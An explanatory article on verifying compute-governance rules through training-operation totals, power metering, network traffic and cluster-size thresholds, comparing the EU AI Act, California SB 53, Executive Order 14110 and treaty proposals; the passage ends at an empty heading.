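# Detecting large AI training runs from total compute and network traffic

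## What a totals-only meter measures and why one is wanted

An inspector knows that a data center holds 50,000 accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's H100. The inspector may count them and perhaps read an electricity meter or a network traffic counter, but may not see the code, the data or the models. The inspector must then judge whether anyone there is training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can do. Regulators who write rules for large training runs and cloud companies that rent out machines by the hour face the same problem, as would the parties to any treaty on AI development.

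The figure of 50,000 is easier to check than what a site is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, report that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100). But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a "large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used".

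### Training and inference

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. A forward pass is one run of that procedure. Inference is the use of a model to produce text, images or other outputs. It consists only of forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged.

Training changes the model's weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and then works backward to calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. These slopes, one per weight, make up the gradient. The computer then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with the next batch. Pretraining, the first and usually largest phase, repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or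 months.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass needs about twice as many operations (single additions or multiplications) as the forward pass. A training step therefore takes about three times as many operations as inference on the same data. An inspector who has only the total number of operations can't distinguish training from inference on three times as much data.

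### One model on many accelerators

A large model does not fit in the memory of one accelerator, and one accelerator would take far too long to train it. Engineers therefore divide the work across a cluster, a set of accelerators networked to work on one job. *G-Core* (2025), a paper on a system for training language models, briefly defines the usual methods of spreading the work.

- **Data parallelism:** each device holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of data.
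- **Tensor parallelism:** several devices share the arithmetic inside a single layer of the model.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** each device holds one stage of the model, and small batches pass from stage to stage as on an assembly line.
- **Expert parallelism:** in a "mixture-of-experts" model, where each piece of input passes through only some of the sub-networks, different devices hold different sub-networks.

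Large runs combine these methods. Each accelerator in a group holds part of one copy of the model, and many such groups train in parallel on different data.

Those copies have to synchronize. If a hundred copies each processed their own batch and adjusted their weights using only their own gradient, they would diverge into a hundred different models, each trained on a hundredth of the data. To remain one model, the copies must combine their gradients before the weights change. They usually do this with an all-reduce, which *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) describes as summing the values from all devices and copying the sum back to every one of them. In conventional training this happens at every step, and the amount of data sent grows with the number of weights. This is the main reason a training cluster needs a fast interconnect, the network that joins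 accelerators within and between servers.

Two copies of a model that answer different users exchange no gradients, because neither is changing. Inference can still produce heavy network traffic, since tensor parallelism requires accelerators to exchange many intermediate results in inference as well as in training. The same paper notes that engineers typically confine tensor parallelism to groups of eight accelerators with especially fast links. Regular, heavy traffic among many groups is therefore better evidence of training than heavy traffic within one group, which inference can also produce.

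### How much, and what kind

The inspector has four coarse signals: the number of operations performed, the size of the cluster, the traffic on its interconnect and the power it draws. The inspector can try to use them for two tasks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024), which proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries for regulators, calls the first "compute accounting", which means measuring how much computation took place. It calls the second "workload classification", which means determining whether the computation was training, inference or something unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulation.

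The number of chips and the length of the period are enough to partly answer the first question. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, so fifty thousand of them could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^26 in 30 days. That limit is the same whether the site spent the month on one enormous run, on fifty modest ones or on answering questions from the public. Heim and colleagues observe that a customer's total is useful even when nobody has classified the work, because no single workload can be larger than the total. A small site can therefore show that it did not carry out a forbidden run alone if its whole capacity over the period is less than the run would need. The inspector's site is too big to be cleared this way, because its monthly limit is more than ten times the 10^25 operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

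So the inspector also needs to answer the second question, what kind of work the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that uses both answers. The operator accounts for its chip-hours, the verifier confirms that enough of them went to permitted work, and the remainder must be too small for a prohibited run. Each subtraction requires a judgment about the kind of work done. Classification without a total is also not enough, because it can show that training took place without showing whether the run was large or just a student's experiment.

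### A total and a series of readings

A strict totals-only meter reports one figure per quantity at the end of a period, such as the operations performed or megawatt-hours used in March. Most research on telling training from other work relaxes this by giving the verifier telemetry, meaning readings taken repeatedly while the job runs, but still no code, data or weights. This difference matters a great deal, as the example of power illustrates.

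Baker and colleagues set out how one might get from power to a total of operations. In slightly simplified notation:

N = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

Here P(t) is the power the chips draw at time t, e(t) is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy at that time, and the integral sums their product over the period. The difficult term is e(t), because it depends on the numerical precision of the arithmetic, how much data the chip moves to and from memory, temperature and clock speed. The same reading may therefore be compatible with a "menu of options", one number of operations if the chips were training and another if they were serving users, so estimating the total depends partly on knowing the type of workload.

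The integral also discards the order of the readings. A load that stays at 60 percent all day can have the same daily total as one that swings between 30 and 90 percent every second, and training tends to look like the swinging load. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second in which power is high while the accelerators compute and falls while they exchange gradients. In the paper's simulations, a meter detects this cycle if it samples at least twice a second and averages over no more than half a second. A monthly electricity bill measures the same physical quantity but omits the timing, so it can't show the cycle. The evidence comes from a model of a data center rather than a real one, and the method detects periodic schedules, so other loads with a similar cycle also trigger it.

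Rahman and Tajdari use a richer series, with nine different readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second from each accelerator's built-in sensors.

### Meters and caps

A meter records what the hardware did but doesn't limit it, as a cap would. Proposals often conflate the two, partly because one component can serve as either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty proposed mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and notes that the H100 already contains counters for operations and traffic. Additional logic that halts the chip when the count reaches a licensed maximum would turn the meter into a cap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that encrypted links between accelerators could show which of them belong to one cluster,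 or could limit how many may join.

The cap most relevant to the inspector's case is a limit on bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart consider dividing a data center into pods of, for example, 128 accelerators, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. Text for users passes easily through the slow links, but gradients for a large model do not. The inspector would then have much less to infer, because the pods could not efficiently take part in a large run even if their owner wanted them to. The cap could also hinder permitted work, since services that handle images or video may need more bandwidth than it allows, and a change in training methods could make it obsolete.

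Also, a wrong cap stops a lawful job, whereas a wrong reading hopefully leads only to a question and an explanation. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

### The customer and the operator

Who is being watched matters as much as what the meter measures. In the milder case, the company that owns the machines watches a cloud customer. The customer controls its own programs, but not the host's operating system, the software that divides a machine among customers, or the hardware. For billing and maintenance, the provider already records which accelerators a customer rents and for how long, and generally also power and network traffic. Heim and colleagues judge the billing data highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. A customer with something to hide can reshape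 the job, usually at some loss of speed, but cannot tamper with the meter.

In the harder case, the verifier is an outsider, such as a regulator or inspectors from another country, and the party being watched is the hardware's operator. The operator owns the building and controls all the software, quite possibly including the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results for this case assume some hardware safeguard that stops the operator from switching off, altering or faking the readings. Existing chips offer little protection of this kind. Ansari considers today's performance counters the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary, because their designers meant them for debugging and firmware can access them.

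One response is to move the meter out of the operator's control. Kimpson and colleagues describe a tamper-resistant sensor clamped around a cable that feeds the facility. It doesn't rely on the chips being trustworthy, but it measures only the combined load of every job behind that cable. Even a reliable meter is not enough if the operator is a state. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could slow its training by 20 percent to make it look like inference, and could easily tolerate the delay.

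The milder case probably covers less frontier training than it first appears. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with data center companies. In these arrangements, the provider that is supposed to watch the customer either is the customer or depends on it for business, so the regulator again has to check the operator itself.

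### Why coarse signals, and where the idea began

All these quantities are attractive because they can be measured without access to content. Cloud companies promise not to inspect their customers' code and data, and AI developers guard their weights as their most valuable property. Scher and Thiergart suggest that between rival states, AI code could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. A meter that records only totals is far less intrusive than a standing right to inspect content, which would resemble a backdoor in encrypted messaging.

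*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, is an early proposal to verify rules on training by monitoring computing hardware. Its scheme relied on much more than totals. At random moments, firmware on each accelerator would copy the portion of the weights in its memory to storage and record a hash, a short fingerprint that only that copy would match. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of accelerators, and the two sides would check that the transcripts led to the recorded weights, using a procedure meant to keep the contents confidential. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. The total amount of training computation was one of the facts the scheme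 would establish.

The sampling arithmetic explains why inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Let C be the number of accelerators an owner has, and k the number that the prohibited part of a run must occupy for one inspection period of T days. If each saves on average f snapshots a day, a randomly chosen accelerator carries evidence with probability

q = (k / C) · (1 − e^(−fT))

and the inspectors need at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) samples to catch the run with probability p. Take an owner of 100,000 H100s, a prohibited part of about 10^25 operations, 30-day periods and one snapshot every ten days. At least 3,800 or so of the accelerators must take part, q is about 3.6 percent, and Shavit arrives at 771 inspections a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. That is fewer than one accelerator in a hundred.

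Accelerators also run climate models and other scientific work. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a given chip was training a neural network, and so should be saving snapshots, or doing an unrelated job exempt from oversight. This was the scheme's weak point, and more sampling would not fix it. Until someone found a reliable method, some chips would have to go without the logging firmware, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that their owner allowed the verifier to monitor. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still listed workload classification as an unsolved problem.

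## Counting operations

A developer can estimate the operations in a training run either from the model or from the hardware. The estimate from the model takes one line:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (another name for the weights), and D the number of tokens the model processes in training, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, because it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a sum. The backward pass takes twice as many, which adds the other four.

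For example, Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

D includes repeated tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how companies should apply the EU's AI Act. In one worked example, a developer trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission counts about 10 trillion tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters that process a given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large that has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training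 tokens, that makes 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4 × 10^25 and wrongly suggest that the run was bigger than Llama's.

The estimate from the hardware is a product of four quantities:

C = n · t · H · U

Here n is the number of chips, t the time they run, H their published peak rate in operations per second, and U the utilization, the average share of that peak the chips reach. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 percent utilization it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of Llama's size takes about 27 million H100-hours. The inspector's 50,000 accelerators could finish it in 22 days.

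The same number of operations could come from answering questions, which takes two operations per parameter per token instead of six. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 by twice 405 billion gives about 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as Meta used in training. For a service with 100 million users, that is about 1,300 tokens per user per day for a year, counting both prompts and replies. A popular chatbot could easily reach this, so a meter reading of 3.8 × 10^25 operations could equally come from a year of ordinary service or a frontier training run.

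### The thresholds and who does the counting

Lawmakers have nevertheless made the number of training operations the usual trigger for rules on frontier models. One reason is that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, but has to reserve the computing capacity beforehand. The AI Act relies on this point, noting in its recitals that companies can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

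| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | In effect from October 2023 to January 2025 | Developer |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Obligations since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Developer, who notifies the Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Developer |
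| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Developer |
| International agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Ban on training above 10^24 | Proposal | Developer, under outside monitoring |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and far above the proposed international ceiling, but below the American thresholds. Rahman (2026) compares most of these rules in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and reports that the proposal by Scher and colleagues would also ban fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 operations and allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. The executive order was much less demanding. Until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, developers above its threshold had to report their training runs and disclose how they managed security and risk.

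Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model above the threshold is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities". A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but has to supply the evidence. The guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

The Commission tells providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they must keep tracking the total, since later training of the same model also counts. They may use either formula or another method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent, and they must document their assumptions. That margin is reasonable for a forecast, but it matters near the threshold, because a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith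 may actually be over it, at 1.04 × 10^25. A verifier trying to catch false declarations can't expect to detect discrepancies smaller than that margin.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). According to Ansari, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research center, recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Commission can change it without new legislation from Parliament, and an internal note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi wrote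 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", which covers arithmetic with both whole numbers and fractions. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the duties fall on whoever "trained or initiated the training" of the model, and some of them apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An analysis by the California Assembly notes that the state's Department of Technology may advise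 legislators on redefining who is covered as technology changes. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, and the state has opened registration, The Paypers reported in November 2026.

Under all the enacted rules, then, the party that produces the count also has the most to lose from a high one. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure is accurate, or whether a developer has reported every relevant run. The EU's new powers let the Commission investigate a company it already suspects, but they don't provide a measurement that would give it grounds for suspicion.

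### Why chip-hours give only a ceiling

Chip-hours are the easiest part of the hardware formula to check from outside. With utilization set at 100 percent, they give an upper limit on the number of operations, like the one already worked out for the inspector's site. The true number is lower because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and stand idle when a job fails, but it is hard to say how much lower.

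In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reports 370,000 H100-hours for a language model. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilization and estimates about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At full utilization, the total would be 1.3 × 10^24. If training above 10^24 operations were banned, a verifier couldn't tell from the chip-hours alone whether this developer had complied. The verifier would have to trust the developer's utilization figure or find a way to measure it.

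The ceiling also depends on the number format, because a chip can multiply short numbers faster than long ones. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, peaks at 19.5 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion in 16-bit floating-point formats and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. To get a ceiling, a verifier has to assume the chip's fastest format, even if nobody at the site reports using it. The inspector's monthly limit of 1.3 × 10^26 assumed 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips could run twice as fast in an 8-bit format, as an A100 can, the limit would double.

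The European Commission instructs providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. This keeps the rule simple, but a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit floating-point arithmetic may perform twice as many countable operations in the same chip-hours without necessarily getting a better model. The AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, whereas SB 53 also includes integer operations, so the choice between integer and floating-point formats could in principle affect whether an operation counts at all.

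A meter inside each chip that counted operations would remove the uncertainty about utilization. Ansari classifies such meters as needing research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to build them and another four years before enough chips contain them. But even a perfect meter would give the wrong number for the law, because it would count the operations the hardware performed, and the law is based on the operations that went into the model.

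The difference can be large. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. If they recompute everything, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A run of Llama's size would then show up on the counter as 5.1 × 10^25 operations, a third more than the formula gives, with no change in the trained model. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out. They may also leave out:

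- evaluations and safety tests of the model;
- exploratory experiments that contribute only through what the researchers learn;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one.

Some inference counts as training compute. When a developer uses a model to generate training data and doesn't publish the data, the forward passes that produced it belong in the total. If the model wrote 100 samples and the developer kept the best 10, all 100 count. The same forward passes would not count if the developer published the data or ran them as a safety test. Counting operations can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in what the developer did with the output. A verifier can therefore use a total from the hardware to show that a declaration is too low to explain the site's activity, but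 would need the developer's records to learn the legal total.

### Whether electricity can check a declared count

Suppose an operator declares that a machine performed a certain number of operations in a month. Metering its electricity looks like a good check, since every operation uses energy and the verifier can put its own meter on the power cable. If the machine used much more energy than the declared work should need, it was also running something else.

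Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared work such a meter could miss. The same researchers studied the one-second rhythm of training in a power signal, but here they leave rhythm aside and use only the total energy. They start from the power that a chip draws at any moment:

P = r · F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy used by each operation. P₀ is the overhead, the power used for everything except arithmetic, such as leakage and cooling. If r were a fixed property of the chip, a verifier could calculate F by subtracting P₀ from the total power and dividing by r.

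As in Baker and colleagues' formula, though, the energy per operation depends on the work. A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and the energy per switch is proportional to the square of the supply voltage. A longer number format makes more transistors switch for each operation. The values of the numbers matter too, since multiplying by zero leaves most of the circuit unchanged and uses little energy. Fetching numbers from more distant memory uses more. A faster clock does not in itself change the energy per operation, because it raises the power and the number of operations in proportion, but the voltage usually rises with clock speed, and that increases the energy per operation. The operator controls all of these factors, and a meter on the cable cannot measure them separately.

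Kimpson and colleagues measured the effects on an A100 by running the same matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, operand values and memory location. Number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, operand values by 1.88 and memory location by only 1.04. Memory location would probably matter more for work that moves more data per operation. They could not vary the voltage because they could not set the clock on the computing platform, so they used a factor of about 1.5 based on the physics of the device. At the extremes, a 32-bit operation on unfavorable numbers used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and an 8-bit operation on zeros used 0.79. One joule could therefore power between 51 billion and 1.3 trillion operations.

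### Deriving the bound

The calculation gives the verifier two things. The meter is honest, and the declared work really took place in its declared format, which the verifier has confirmed by some other method. What remains is to find out how much extra work could have run alongside it. The energy over the whole period is then the sum of three parts:

E = r_d · C_d + r_h · C_h + E₀

C_d is the number of declared operations and C_h the number of hidden ones, r_d and r_h are their average energy costs, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier measures E and knows C_d. It does not know r_d exactly, only that it lies between r_min and r_max, and it knows the overhead only within a range. An honest operator might have had expensive numbers to multiply and a high overhead. To avoid accusing that operator, the verifier must accept any total up to

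E ≤ r_max · C_d + E₀_max

A dishonest operator benefits from this allowance. It can run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low, and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Substituting the first expression into the second and solving for C_h gives the most that the energy total permits:

C_h ≤ [(r_max − r_min) · C_d + (E₀_max − E₀_min)] / r_h

It is convenient to express this as a share of what the machine could do if it ran the declared format at its peak rate F for the entire period. Let u be the share of that capacity which the declared work uses, and ΔP the width of the overhead range in watts. Then

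energy slack = u · (r_max − r_min) / r_h + ΔP / (r_h · F)

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share u of the period, which leaves at most 1 − u. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, then

free capacity = γ · (1 − u)

The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound is the smaller of the two:

β = min[energy slack, free capacity]

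Declaring more work lets the operator account for more of the energy that hidden work uses, but it leaves less computing time for that work. Energy is the tighter limit when u is low and computing time is when u is high, so the operator can hide the most work at the value of u where the two limits are equal.

On the A100, the declared work in a 16-bit format uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The hidden work uses 8-bit integer operations, which run twice as fast and take 0.51 picojoules each. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by running a fixed burst of declared work in a ten-second window, adding varying amounts of hidden work, and recording how much the energy rose with each addition. The result is lower than the 0.79 picojoules mentioned above because it excludes the baseline power, which the machine would have drawn anyway. To estimate the overhead, they measured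 the chip's power in several idle states, from a cold start to just after heavy use. After an allowance for meter error, the range is 41.2 watts wide.

The spread of 1.09 picojoules in the declared cost, divided by 0.51, is 2.14. Hidden operations at 312 trillion per second would draw 159 watts, so the 41.2 watts of uncertain overhead can pay for 0.26 of a machine. The two limits become

energy slack = 2.14u + 0.26

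free capacity = 2(1 − u)

They meet at u = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. An energy meter therefore can't rule out hidden operations amounting to 116 percent of what the machine could do in the whole period at its declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the machine can do the hidden operations faster than operations in the declared format.

At full declared utilization the bound is zero, since no time is left for anything else, but large training runs don't come close to the peak rate. The Commission's examples assume 50 percent utilization, and at that level the bound is still 1.0. The calculation treats a chip that waits for data during half of an honest run as if it were free for half of the time. Uncertainty about utilization therefore weakens the energy check as well as the chip-hour ceiling, and leaves the bound near its worst value.

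### What the figures of 1.16, 0.41 and 0.059 mean

The figure of 1.16 is a cautious upper bound. It is calculated as if the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work could all use the fewest resources possible at once, which a real schedule might not achieve. Replacing Nvidia's published peak speeds with the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached lowers the bound to 0.91. If the verifier could assume that the hidden work used a 16-bit format, as large-scale pretraining most likely would, it would fall to 0.66.

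To see how much of the gap was real, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy. One run was honest. The other did its declared work with less energy and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit operations. They counted the hidden work as undetected if the total energy stayed within three standard deviations of the honest average. The largest amount that went undetected was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, with declared work at about 22 percent utilization, and it stayed under the threshold by less than 1 percent of the honest energy. The formula gives 0.72 at that utilization, so the true limit there lies between the two.

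These hidden operations use about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which does no useful training. More realistic hidden work was also measured, using 8-bit versions of a transformer block (the unit that a language model repeats many times) processing real text. It used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, nearly five times as much. Putting 2.53 into the formula in place of 0.51, with everything else unchanged, lowers the bound from 1.16 to about 0.40. So an operation count that is off by more than a whole machine's worth does not mean that a whole machine's worth of useful work could go unnoticed, though 40 percent still leaves a lot of room for a treaty violation.

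The bound can fall much further if the verifier knows more. Kimpson and colleagues add conditions one after another, and each assumes that the previous ones hold:

| What the verifier can check or assume | Bound, as a share of the machine |
|---|---|
| Declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| Verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured transformer blocks | 0.071 |
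| Overhead is that of a chip already in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work improves the bound most in absolute terms. The verifier can then work out how much energy the declared operations should have used, so an operator can no longer blame high energy use on numbers that take more energy to process. However, the verifier needs the declared program and its data, which is far more access than a meter that reports only totals requires. The verifier also needs the clock speed, because the clock affects the voltage and the voltage affects the energy. Without the clock speed, the rerun barely improves the bound, which stays near 1. A chip could report its own clock, a site could fix it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from outside, but Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods deployable yet.

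The value of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's hardware matches the operator's to within about 0.05 picojoules per operation. Three more A100s of the same type were within 2 or 3 percent of the first, which supports the assumption for identical chips. Nobody has measured the difference across chip generations or cooling systems. With a mismatch of 0.2 picojoules, which might occur between chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54.

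The step to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the operator's aims, because inspectors cannot establish what resources undeclared work uses. Kimpson and colleagues say that their two transformer configurations are examples and that some other useful computation may use fewer resources. The assumption seems fair when the worry is a hidden language model, though an operator under inspection would have a strong incentive to find such a computation. At 0.059, most of the remaining bound comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trusted on-site measurement of the overhead would lower the bound to 0.030.

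Even 0.059 may be too large. If the same fraction held for the inspector's site, with its monthly limit of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, the operator could hide about 7.6 × 10^24 operations a month. The hidden operations would pass the European threshold in the second month, and would reach the ceiling of 10^24 in the proposed international agreement in about four days. A fraction that would be harmless on a small cluster can conceal a prohibited run on a large one, so the precision the meter needs depends on the size of the site as well as on the rule.

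Nobody yet knows whether the fraction holds for a whole site. Kimpson and colleagues tested A100s one at a time on a single cluster and read the energy from each chip's own counter. A verifier would have to use an external meter, which also measures cooling and power conversion losses, so the overhead could vary over a wider range. The amount of work the operator of a large site can hide also depends on how it spreads the declared work over thousands of chips, because it can keep some busy and leave others nearly free. The researchers leave the calculation for many chips as an open problem.

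## Cluster size as a trigger for scrutiny

A verifier can learn a cluster's size before anyone uses the cluster. Size is a capacity, measured in operations per second, whereas the totals discussed so far are numbers of operations. If the inspector's 50,000 accelerators are H100s, they can perform about 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That capacity is the same whether they are training a model, running one to answer questions or sitting idle. A rule based on size therefore identifies who could soon carry out a large run, but it can't establish whether anyone has done so.

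### The American tests

Besides its threshold of 10^26 operations for models, Executive Order 14110 had one for hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) contains a provisional test for such clusters. The machines had to be

- in the same data center;
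- "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", so that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them through other machines;
- capable in theory of "10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI".

At the H100's 16-bit peak, the last condition takes about 101,000 chips. At 40 percent utilization they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the time they need to reach the order's other threshold is

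10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

The smallest reportable cluster could thus complete the smallest reportable run in a month. The inspector's site, about half the size, would need 58 days. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment on US export controls, arrive at nearly the same figure, 48,000 H100s for 60 days, and estimate the rental cost at $350 million or more. A site below the cluster threshold could therefore have produced a model above the model threshold, and the government would have had only the developer's own report to rely on.

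The number of chips needed to reach the threshold also depends on the number format, which the order didn't specify. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so about 50,500 of them would be enough, and the inspector's site would fall 1 percent short. Chip makers also advertise a higher peak speed for sparse matrices, in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Using that peak would halve the required number of chips again.

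The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule on September 11, 2024, for machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" that could exceed 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity" (Federal Register, 2024). This wording settled the sparsity question but did not specify a number format. The rule also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. Tripling the network threshold would probably have excluded few AI clusters, since Rahman gives 400 Gbit/s or more as standard in modern data centers. Companies would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter, including about clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

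The rule apparently never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) is still listed as a proposal. Its comment period closed in October 2024, and President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025. A more recent US draft rule on chip exports also sorted buyers by planned computing capacity, and it treated shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips as modest. Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 that the government had withdrawn that draft. The thresholds now in force in the EU and California are based on the number of operations, not cluster size.

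### A line at 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with a cluster-size threshold more than 6,000 times lower. The treaty would ban any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the threshold, as would every supercomputer.

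The draft counts chips as one set if they are in the same place, if the combined bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to work together. A set exceeds the threshold if it is faster than 16 H100s or has more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The memory test makes it harder to train a large model on many small sets, because each set can hold only a limited part of the model. Scher and colleagues wanted the threshold high enough to leave private individuals alone, and 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centers. They also wanted it low enough to make an illegal training run on unmonitored chips impractically slow.

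Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second. They would take five years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations, or two and a half years in 8-bit arithmetic. But they would reach 10^22, the level above which the treaty requires approval and monitoring, in 18 days. The cluster-size threshold therefore offers little protection against runs just above that level, and the authorities would depend on the developer's report or an informant to learn of them.

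| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce proposal | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in operations per second | 10^20 (about 101,000 H100s) | Above 10^20, without sparsity | Above 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Memory | No test | No test | Above 1,280 gigabytes |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s combined, unless the chips share a site or a job |
| Location | One data center | Any | Any |
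| Time for the smallest covered cluster to reach 10^24 operations | 7 hours | 7 hours | 5 years |

The American threshold would be nearly useless for enforcing the treaty, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s, a hundredth of the reportable size, reaches 10^24 operations in 29 days. The treaty's threshold covers that cluster, but it also covers any university department or start-up with three good servers, so exceeding it can't be grounds for suspicion. It only determines which chips inspectors monitor, and they still need another way to find out what the chips are doing. It can also miss many small sets of chips working together over ordinary internet connections, which Rahman's simulations suggest is feasible at extra cost.

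### Learning the size from outside

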